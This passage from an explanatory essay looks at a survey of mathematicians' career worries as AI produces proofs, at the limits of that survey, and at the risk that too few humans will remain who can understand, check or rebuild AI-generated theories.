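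The survey can't support a conclusion that strong. It spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and Brandenberger and colleagues warn that it was not a rigorous scientific study. The question asked which way people's chances had moved but not how far, so a drop from 90 per cent to 85 counts the same as a drop from 90 to 10. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 per cent had decided to. Many young mathematicians left universities before AI could prove theorems, and the survey has no earlier figures for comparison. Nearly all the answers came before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, and all came before the Riemann proof, so opinions may have changed since.

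The survey didn't measure expertise either. Mathematics loses expertise when experts leave without passing on what they know, or when those who stay stop practising. Expertise can also be missing from the start. One respondent's project had stalled for several weeks because it depended on an AI-generated paper whose main theorem was impossible to make out, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly.

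The most worrying possibility is that too few people will be left to explain AI's proofs after they have been checked. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if digesting such proofs became their main creative task. More than half said no, according to DeepTech, and one respondent found it hard to imagine that anyone would fund such work on a large scale. If people act on these answers, the shortage could come just as AI's results pile up. Another respondent expected mathematics to attract different people instead.

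### Would a few specialists be enough?

Most people leave general relativity to physicists, so a society doesn't need everyone to understand its theories. A few specialists can find errors, answer a regulator's questions and train their successors. But if only one person understands a theory, nobody else is qualified to contradict her. If five people understand it but all work for the company that owns the AI, outsiders can't get an independent opinion. A small group may also fail to convince others that it understands a theory, as supporters of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture have found.

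If only machines understood the theory, the fisherman could put his objection about the cod to one machine and ask another to check the reply. This could meet most practical needs if the machines were right and honest, but people would struggle to confirm that they were. Jeannot calls this an intellectual dependency with "no obvious exit", because people might need AI to explain theories as well as to produce them.

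People would be in the most trouble if the machines broke down or their owner withdrew them. People could still make the drugs they already had, but if bacteria became resistant to an antibiotic, nobody would know the theory needed to design a new one. Training a few specialists would help protect against this, if people could learn the theory at all. The specialists would need to know it well enough to rebuild it and teach it to others, but they wouldn't need to match the machines at extending it.
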